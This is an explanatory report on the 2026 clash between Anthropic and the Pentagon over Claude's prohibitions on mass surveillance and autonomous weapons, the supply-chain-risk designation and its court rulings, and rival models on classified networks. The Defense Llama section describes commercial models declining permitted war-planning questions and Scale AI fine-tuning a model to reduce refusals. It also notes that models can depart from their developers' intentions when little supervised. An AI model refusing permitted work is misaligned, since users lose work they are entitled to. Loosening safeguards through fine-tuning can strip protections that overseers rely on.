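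## The usage policy that bound the military's use of Claude

Anthropic's usage policy prohibited the military from using Claude, the Pentagon's most widely used classified model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over these two prohibitions. Both were in force on 11 February 2026, while the two sides were still negotiating.

### How a company's terms reached the military

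Military users reached Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work. Anthropic could therefore impose its terms without the Pentagon signing them. In his memo of 2 March, Emil Michael acknowledged that such terms applied, describing one use of Claude as "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor.

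This arrangement made the policy awkward to enforce, even in principle. If a military user broke it, Anthropic's most obvious complaint would have been against the platform company, a partner it relied on to reach the military.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military version of Anthropic's usage policy in force in January 2026 had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, which include breaking into an adversary's computers. The military version had contained the two prohibitions from the start, before the dispute began.

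Three invented requests show where the limits lay.

The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so an Air Force officer could ask Claude to read 300 intercepted messages and list the radar sites that a foreign army had moved. Anthropic had not ruled out helping the military to fight, and the officer could also ask for help finding a flaw in the software that connects the radars, even if the purpose was to disable them before an air raid.

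For example, the policy prohibited an official who had location records from the phones of ten million Americans from using Claude to identify everyone who attended a protest and write a profile of each, even if the department's lawyers had concluded that this was legal. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the lawyers' conclusion would have been enough to permit it.

In the third request, which is harder, small boats are approaching a warship, and its captain wants Claude to work out from sensor data which ones are attacking and assign a missile to each. An officer then has four seconds to cancel before the missiles launch. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which later heard a second case about the dispute, said a model is fully autonomous when it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches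 the attack. Here Claude would do nearly all of that, but a human could stop the launch. The Navy might call this human control, while Anthropic might answer that nobody can make a real decision in four seconds. Lawyers would have to settle the question well before such an encounter.

### A promise that no software enforced

If the official with the phone records had gone ahead on a classified network, Claude Gov's monitor could not have blocked the answer or alerted Anthropic. The official would have received the profiles unless the model refused to produce them.

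The D.C. Circuit put more weight on what Anthropic builds into the model. It noted that Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. According to the court, built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

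The California court's finding that the policy was purely contractual does not rule out refusals by the model itself. Anthropic had no switch that turned off surveillance work, but a model trained to value privacy might still have refused to profile protesters. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to worry about refusals. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are weak evidence about Claude Gov, however, because they involved the commercial model.

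An "any lawful use" clause would not have solved that problem, because it does not change the model's training. It also would not have addressed the government's later fear of secret alterations. The government said this fear applied regardless of the Pentagon's rights under the contract. Judge Rita Lin took that statement as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation just by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

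### From GenAI.mil to an ultimatum

The negotiations began in autumn 2025 with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

From 4 December to 4 March, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged e-mails and draft contract language. On 15 January Amodei explained in detail the limits Anthropic wanted. He wrote that they were based on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Lin described the private talks as consistently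 respectful.

Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. His March memo called this "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and she treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions. Allowing exceptions makes a policy more flexible, but if Michael's account is right, an officer who needed one during an operation would have had to ask a company for permission.

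Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. In a strategy memo that month, Hegseth required the "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. He said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". On 12 February, the day after the Reuters report, Amodei discussed the subject in an interview with the *New York Times*.

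Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

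Those threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that the military could not do without it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Michael's memo of 2 March called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, and Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The negotiations continued, and on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

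### The case for answering only to the law

The Pentagon's argument is about who should control the armed forces in a democracy. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and a court can stop an illegal programme, but none of them chooses the head of an AI company. On this view, when Anthropic prohibits something that Congress has left legal, it makes a public decision that it has no authority to make. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

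The captain of the warship needs to know before an attack which tools the crew may use. A phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" can be interpreted in different ways, so a cautious lawyer may tell the crew to switch off a tool that the policy allows. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because a system that combines software from ten companies could come with ten sets of moral conditions. The conditions may also change. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

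Even if Anthropic could not enforce its policy, the prohibitions would still have limited what commanders could do, because a department that keeps its contracts would obey them.

There is less evidence that the prohibitions had hindered the military. The Pentagon had worked under them for about two years and had praised Claude throughout. The Pentagon's main example of a problem was the Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority described this as a dispute over whether the contract prohibited that use, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. But there was little left to dispute, because Michael wrote in his own memo that the use was clearly permitted, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object.

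Democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from another company. Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could do so. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that declining to do business was the less intrusive measure that Congress requires agencies to consider first. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order that Anthropic keep supplying its services for six months, although the period was also that long because Claude was hard to remove.

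### The case for keeping two prohibitions

Anthropic gave a technical reason for the limit on weapons. It had trained and tested Claude and concluded that the model could not yet carry out fully autonomous strikes reliably. A supplier that reaches such a conclusion has good reason to say so and to refuse to sell its product for that purpose. An analyst may notice when a language model misreads a report, but nobody checks a fully autonomous strike before the missile launches. Lin listed as undisputed that such models can depart from their developers' intentions and that the risk rises when they act with little supervision.

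Surveillance raises a different problem, because the model may be too effective. Phone records and messages about millions of people used to be of limited value because governments had too few staff to read them, but a language model can read them all. Anthropic argued that a surveillance programme could therefore be legal mainly because Congress had never imagined it. The company also warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, a legitimate search for a foreign spy's contacts could produce files on hundreds of Americans who had only exchanged e-mails with the same embassy.

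Some of the best support for the technical argument came from Anthropic's opponents. Michael's memo described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". They offered this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason to keep such a model away from autonomous weapons. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so the same reasoning applies to the models the Pentagon was buying from other labs under the clause Anthropic had refused.

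The argument has two weaknesses. First, Lin's account of Claude's unreliability in these roles relies on Anthropic's own e-mails and declarations, and the Pentagon has people who test models before deployment. If reliability were the only concern, the two sides could have agreed on a test for Claude to pass before the military used it in a weapon. Second, reliability was not Anthropic's only concern. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and its objection to mass surveillance would grow stronger as the models improved. The Pentagon was right that a company was making a moral judgement. Whether that was improper depends on whether one sees Anthropic as governing the military or as declining to sell it something.

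Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about the uses themselves than the quarrel suggests. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the prohibitions would have restricted it little at the time. But a later secretary could change that intention without asking Congress, and the department's own rules did not ban autonomous lethal force. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon's present intentions written into the contract, while the Pentagon wanted to remain free to change them. In one e-mail Michael asked Anthropic to trust the "principle of all lawful use cases".

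### Two designations and two courts

The label "supply chain risk" comes from laws that Congress passed to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation of Anthropic unprecedented. The Pentagon actually issued two designations. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that one rests on a statute in Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, and the other on a statute in Title 41, which covers public contracts. Congress requires challenges under the Title 41 statute to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

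Hegseth's announcement on X went further than the formal designations. He wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The formal Title 10 designation covered only purchases for national security systems. Lin ruled that the law gave Hegseth no power to order the wider boycott.

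| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether the procedure was fair | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |
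| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording gave the Pentagon an easier case in Washington. An American company with a Top Secret clearance is certainly a "person", but calling it an "adversary" is a stretch. The Title 41 law also covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product, while the Title 10 law uses "otherwise subvert". Both laws, however, require the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record showing which of these measures officials had considered.

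On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin reasoned that Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without trouble and that the government acted against it only after the dispute became public. She pointed to Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and to passages in Michael's memo about the company's statements to the press. The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that Anthropic had advocated AI safety since its founding without trouble and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's view that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

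The timing does not show whether the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and the most prominent criticism. Michael's memo is more useful. It lists Anthropic's contract demands among the reasons for the designation, as one would expect from the majority's account, but it also says that the company's conduct in the press raised the risk. A company's interviews have no obvious bearing on whether it will sabotage its software. Both motives were probably present, but Lin's ruling explains the memo more fully than the majority's account does.

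The D.C. Circuit had shown deference early, when it refused on 8 April to suspend the Title 41 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. In September Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined.

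Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

Critics of the ruling focused on the majority's broad reading of the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, when Congress's own statements gave a different account of the threats the law was meant to address. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling left contractors less certain about what could count as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable, because even a contractor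 that promises not to sabotage its products cannot easily know which refusals in a negotiation will make the government suspect that it might.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Title 41 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling lets military contractors use it in their other business.

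## Other language models cleared for classified systems

Reuters reported on 11 February 2026, without giving a source, that "Only one AI company – Anthropic – is available in classified settings through third parties". By that date Microsoft had announced OpenAI's models for its Secret and Top Secret clouds, Google had announced Gemini for its own classified hardware, and the Army had put a chatbot on SIPRNet.

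Other versions of the claim assert different things. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* called Claude "the only commercial AI system approved for classified use". In February Scientific American wrote that tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI "aren't yet running inside the military's classified networks". Emil Michael said in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", but it could have depended on one model even if it had approved several.

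The Reuters sentence includes access "through third parties", and Claude itself reached the military through Palantir and Amazon. The sentence therefore can't be defended by leaving out OpenAI's models just because Microsoft hosted them.

### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's clouds

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service. In May 2024 it said it had put GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud, cut off from the internet, for the Pentagon to test, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. The model was not accredited for wider use at that point.

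Azure OpenAI received accreditation in January 2025 to operate in the Top Secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). The service included GPT-4o, and prompts stayed inside the government cloud, where OpenAI could not access them. Phillips's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) reported that DISA approved the service at IL6, the Secret level, a few weeks later. The Top Secret approval could come first because separate authorities grant the two.

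On 15 January 2026, 27 days before the Reuters report, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) announced that both clouds now had GPT-5.2, which it called Azure OpenAI's "newest frontier reasoning model". At least one of Anthropic's rivals therefore had a current model at those levels, so the Reuters sentence is inaccurate even if it refers only to current models.

Pentagon offices still needed an authority to operate for each application they built on the service. Microsoft said that government customers had asked for faster access and had influenced the release date, so some of them probably planned to use the model, but Microsoft did not name any.

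Phillips named Palantir, the company that brought Claude to the military, as an early adopter of Azure OpenAI in both classified clouds. Palantir therefore had access to OpenAI's models as well. Phillips also mentioned a contract under which Scale AI and Microsoft would help two regional military headquarters, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, draft operations plans. Neither example shows that an officer had done classified work with an OpenAI model.

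Outsiders have to rely largely on Microsoft to learn what the Secret approval covers. Microsoft publishes a list of covered services but refers anyone who wants the authorisation letter to DISA.

OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, that it had not previously entered a contract for classified deployment because its safeguards and systems were not ready. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had turned down classified deals "that Anthropic took", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

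Both statements are compatible with Microsoft's announcements, because Microsoft supplied the service under its own terms. The arrangement was not new. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relayed a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, when OpenAI's policy still banned military use. A lab's account of its contracts therefore doesn't reliably show where its models are in use. The same Gizmodo article said that Azure OpenAI had received Top Secret approval in 2025 and also that Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for the military's classified systems.

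The clearest case of an OpenAI model running on a classified network is outside the Pentagon. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3. Researchers at the nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine, and their planned work included studying how plutonium ages. Because Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, this contradicts the Reuters sentence if "classified settings" means the whole US government, but not if it means only military networks.

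### Gemini on Google's disconnected hardware

Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced in 2024 that the Pentagon could use Google Distributed Cloud, the company's disconnected cloud, for Top Secret missions. The IL6 (Secret) authorisation followed in May 2025. Palmer (2025) wrote in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* that Gemini models "are available now at IL6 and TS" (Top Secret).

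Google's dates make it unclear what "available now" meant. Seven weeks earlier, Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that Gemini was available on the disconnected product, but also that a public preview of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud would not start until the third quarter of the year. Government customers may have had early access, or "available" may have meant that they could order it.

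Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash by name among the services in the IL6 authorisation. But Google last reviewed the list on 20 April 2026, and it does not show when either model was added. Gemini was probably authorised for Secret work by 11 February. The only evidence that it was authorised for Top Secret work is Palmer's sentence and a similar one by Shirodkar, who wrote that Gemini was available on a product authorised at that level.

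Customers also need hardware to run Gemini. Shirodkar said it runs on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which customers could buy through Google or another supplier. Google did not name any military unit that had installed Gemini this way. Palmer mentioned the Navy as a cloud customer but did not connect it to Gemini. Palmer listed translation, speech recognition and text recognition for the portable version, which fits in a rugged case, but did not mention Gemini.

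### Llama in Scale AI's software

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a contractor can copy them into a closed network without Meta's involvement. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI software for the government, did this with Llama 3.

Scale AI announced in May 2023 that it was installing a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. On 4 November 2024 it introduced Defense Llama, which users access through Donovan, Scale's platform for military and intelligence staff.

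Scale built Defense Llama to reduce refusals. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) that ordinary models still refused some questions about war planning after engineers had installed them on classified networks. An officer who asks for a plan during an exercise and is advised to seek a diplomatic solution will soon stop using the model. Scale trained Llama further on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy, and used the intelligence agencies' style guides to set its tone. In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened building with the least damage to a nearby civilian site. Defense Llama discussed the factors to weigh, while another commercial model apologised and declined.

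Tadross said that "some users from combatant commands and other military groups" already had the model on certain networks, but he would not name the networks or the units. His account is more specific than most vendors' announcements, but it came from the seller, and no military user confirmed it publicly.

Scale's position had strengthened by 2026. *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025) described a five-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $100 million that made Donovan available on networks up to Top Secret, including compartmented information. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* product page, still online in February 2026, offered models built on Llama 3, which was by then almost two years old.

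### CamoGPT and Ask Sage

The best evidence of another language model on a military classified network is a 2024 U.S. Marine Corps message to the whole force, *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities*. It described the Army's chatbot CamoGPT as "currently available" on SIPRNet at IL6. It suggested using the chatbot to write awards, summarise reports and draft weekly situation reports, and warned that the results could be entirely wrong.

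The Marine Corps signed that message on 21 October 2024, 17 days before Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced their partnership. Scientific American was therefore wrong to describe Claude as, "by public accounts", the first large language model operating inside classified systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) claimed only that Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. That may well be right, because the Army had installed CamoGPT's models itself.

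A team of eight ran CamoGPT. Aidan Doyle, one of its engineers, told *Army Intelligence* (Comanse, 2025) that the team hosted open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. The Google models were presumably from its open Gemma family, since Google does not publish Gemini's weights. CamoGPT had 75,000 users by August 2025, but that figure combines users on NIPRNet and SIPRNet.

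In January 2026, after CamoGPT had returned to being a research platform, DefenseScoop reported that thousands of people used it daily and that it could still handle certain classified information. Some users probably did real work with it on SIPRNet, but neither the Army nor the Marine Corps has published an example.

Ask Sage's software gives users a choice of models from several developers and can compare their answers. It powers the Army Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which in May 2025 offered OpenAI models, Gemini, Llama and Mistral's models for controlled unclassified information. In *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), an article written using the Workspace, the U.S. Army promised a version for SIPRNet and higher networks "by end of May".

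On 30 June, a month after the deadline, Ask Sage (2025) still described the Army's offering as an IL5 service. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) quoted the company's much broader claim that its product was the "first FedRAMP High, IL5, IL6 and Top Secret authorized solution". The same article reported 19,000 users on the Army's Workspace and a contract to extend it to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands.

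Both claims can be true, because Ask Sage may have had approval for classified work while the Army's installation remained unclassified. No good public evidence shows that the Workspace had reached SIPRNet by February 2026, or which models the company offered at Secret and Top Secret.

### Which "only" the evidence supports

The table shows the furthest stage that public evidence supports for each model on the Pentagon's classified networks as of 11 February 2026. A vendor's announcement counts as evidence of authorisation at most. For the cloud services, authorisation means approval of the service, not of every application built on it.

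| Models and host | Highest level | First evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure | Top Secret | May 2024 for tests, January 2025 for wider use | Authorised |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Top Secret, according to Google | April 2025 | Authorised |
| Llama 3 in Scale AI's Donovan | Top Secret for Donovan; undisclosed for Llama | November 2024 | Authorised; Scale reported users |
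| Open models in CamoGPT | Secret | October 2024 | Available |
| Several developers' models in Ask Sage | Top Secret, according to Ask Sage | June 2025 | Authorised |

Fox News wrongly claimed that Claude was the only commercial system approved for classified use. DISA had approved Azure OpenAI for Secret work a year earlier. The Reuters sentence was also false if taken literally, because CamoGPT made other companies' models available on SIPRNet through a third party, the Army.

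The statement is much better supported if it is limited to a leading lab's flagship model in operational use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not dispute that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. No comparable record exists for GPT-5.2 or Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The difficulty of replacing Claude also fits Michael's word "reliant" better than Reuters' "available". In mid-March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition, although GPT-5.2 had been in Microsoft's classified clouds since January. The change should have been quicker if the military had already built GPT-5.2 into the tools that commanders used, though contract terms may also have caused some of the delay.

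Claude was therefore probably the only flagship model from a major lab that the Pentagon was using to any significant extent for operations on classified networks. The main reason for caution is that Claude's use became known largely through a quarrel that produced leaks, memos and a lawsuit, and there was no such quarrel over Microsoft's service. An intelligence unit could have used GPT-4o at the Top Secret level for a year without the public learning of it. Michael was in a position to know about such use, but when he called the Pentagon "solely reliant" on one model he was arguing for buying several, and he gave no user numbers for Claude or any other model.

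## The 2026 push to put AI models on every network

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In it he told the Pentagon to give its three million military and civilian staff the leading American models "at all classification levels". At the time, Claude was probably the only flagship model in serious operational use on classified networks.

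### Hegseth's deadlines

| What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service, regional or functional command and agency names at least three AI projects to speed up | 8 February 2026 |
| The CDAO sets benchmarks for "model objectivity", to use when buying models | 9 April 2026 |
| The department writes "any lawful use" into any contract through which it buys AI services | 8 July 2026 |
| Seven lead projects, including GenAI.mil, give their first demonstrations | 9 July 2026 |
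| Military users get the latest models | Within 30 days of each public release |

The "any lawful use" order applied to host platforms as well as labs. Companies that supplied Claude to the military had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and the new clause in their Pentagon contracts would have committed them to allowing uses that Anthropic prohibited. This conflict would probably have threatened Anthropic's indirect access to classified networks by July even if Anthropic had never negotiated with the Pentagon directly.

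At least two of the seven lead projects would be hard to carry out without classified information. Agent Network was to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Open Arsenal was to turn technical intelligence about foreign weapons into American weapons "in hours not years". But Hegseth named no lab and set no date for installing models on SIPRNet or JWICS. He put other initiatives in a classified annex, which may contain more on this.

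Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. He wanted staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and to remove obstacles in testing and in granting authorities to operate. He also told the CDAO to get parts of the department to accept one another's approvals quickly, which could save time because each installation of a model otherwise needs its own approval.

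The 30-day target was the most ambitious, and the Pentagon missed it on its unclassified portal. ChatGPT launched there on 31 August without GPT-5.5, which had been available to commercial customers since early June.

Hegseth also ordered programme managers to build systems whose parts another company could replace without the main contractor's help. Seven weeks later, President Trump told the department to remove Claude. Hegseth's order was meant to make such replacements easier, but few systems can have changed by then.

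### What Michael told the executives

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spoke to technology executives at a White House event on 10 February. Jeans and Seetharaman reported the next day, citing two unnamed people, that he had said the military aimed to make AI models available on both unclassified and classified networks. They also quoted an unnamed Pentagon official, who said the department was "moving to deploy frontier AI capabilities across all classification levels".

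No Pentagon official spoke on the record for the story. OpenAI and Anthropic did, but neither said whether it would agree to the request. OpenAI said its new agreement covered only GenAI.mil, and Anthropic described "productive discussions" with the department.

The anonymous sourcing matters less because Hegseth had already put the same aim in his memo and repeated it in a public speech on 12 January. The new information was that Michael had made the request to the companies' executives in person. Jeans and Seetharaman could not determine how or when the Pentagon planned to put chatbots on classified networks. Hegseth did not specify this in his memo either, and the Pentagon may not have known on 11 February, since it had not yet agreed terms with most of the companies.

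### What a model could add, and what an error could cost

Work on classified networks can include planning missions and choosing targets. Officials hoped that models would combine scattered information quickly enough to inform decisions. Suppose an officer must plan an embassy evacuation overnight. Gemini on NIPRNet can help with the passenger list and the fuel request. But the reports needed to choose the safest route, such as intercepted calls between militia commanders and the latest positions of anti-aircraft guns, are on SIPRNet or JWICS. A model there could read several hundred of these reports, list the roads each one mentions and point out where reports conflict.

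Michael argued that some attacks happen too fast for people to handle without AI. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed a podcast interview in which Michael described a swarm of drones approaching a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep. He wanted AI to tell the real drones from the decoys and aim a laser at the real ones. He also described a hypersonic missile that leaves the defenders two minutes to respond. People cannot sort hundreds of objects that quickly, so the case for some automation is strong. His argument gives weaker support for putting chatbots on classified networks, because a program that tracks missiles need not be a language model, and Claude had no connection to weapons. Michael was arguing for the freedom to build such systems later.

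AI researchers warned in the Reuters story that models make mistakes and invent plausible-sounding information, and that this could be deadly in classified settings. In the embassy example, the model might merge two reports and put the guns on the wrong side of a river. An error like that can send a helicopter into range of the guns, whereas an invented regulation in an office memo usually leads to an embarrassing correction.

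Such errors can also be harder to catch. A GenAI.mil user can often check a doubtful answer on the public internet, but an intelligence officer who doubts a sentence about an intercepted call may not have permission to read the original. If someone finds the error, the record of it may be classified too, so outside researchers cannot count how often such errors happen.

In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano argued that the plan to put Grok on classified and unclassified networks amounted to "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority". An officer who chooses which 5 of 200 reports the commander sees already influences the commander's decision. If a model makes that choice, it has the same influence, and the commander may not notice which reports the model left out.

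There is little public evidence on how often models make such errors in military work, and it consists mostly of judgements by interested parties. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. That judgement helped its case in the contract dispute, but a seller gains little commercially from calling its product unreliable. For ordinary tasks, there is Anthropic's statement to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over restrictions. Such praise is some evidence that a tool is useful but poor evidence that it is accurate, because users are satisfied with a plausible fabrication until somebody checks it. According to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, Pentagon officials considered Grok less advanced and less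 reliable than Claude. They still approved a classified agreement for it.

The most useful test would compare staff who use a model with those who don't, because tired analysts also make mistakes, such as reporting guns on the wrong side of a river. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth how the department compared the accuracy of different models and how it checked AI-generated targeting information. She also complained that the Pentagon had offered only the number of users and prompts as evidence of success.

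The Pentagon's position that it need only obey the law does not address information that a model invents, because a commander who bombs the wrong building after an honest mistake may have broken no law. Hegseth's argument about speed addresses the problem better. If a rival's staff can plan an operation in an hour, an American staff that takes a day may lose more lives through delay than it would through a model's errors. This depends on the models' error rates, which the memo does not give.

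### Four labs, one request

| Lab | Position on the Pentagon's terms on 11 February | Position on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Willing to drop most restrictions, but not two | Claude in use through partners |
| Google | Had accepted looser terms for GenAI.mil | In talks; Gemini probably authorised on Google's own classified cloud |
| OpenAI | Had accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil | Needed a new agreement; models authorised on Microsoft's classified clouds |
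| xAI | Had accepted looser terms for GenAI.mil | No agreement yet; signed one by 23 February |

The lab whose model was already used for classified work rejected the Pentagon's terms. The other three had accepted looser terms for an unclassified portal, though two of them did not yet have a working product there.

OpenAI's position changed fastest. On 23 February a source told Axios that a deal was not close and that the Pentagon had contacted the company to "reignite talks", which suggests that they had lapsed. The *New York Times* reported around then that Google was close to a deal, but a defence official disputed that Google was much closer than OpenAI. OpenAI signed first, on 27 February, and Google signed in late April.

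Axios reported that the Pentagon had sped up its negotiations with both companies as it prepared for a possible break with Anthropic, which could mean losing Claude. The need for a replacement strengthened the remaining labs' position, but the possible break also showed them what could happen to a lab that refused.

### From two agreements to eight companies

xAI was the first of the three to sign. A defence official confirmed the agreement to Axios, which had already reported that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI did not comment, and nobody published the text.

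OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's agreement late on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Altman said the agreement reflected a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Responsibility is a looser standard than control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody is supervising when it fires.

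The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. On 2 March, after criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI published additional language it had negotiated with the Pentagon.

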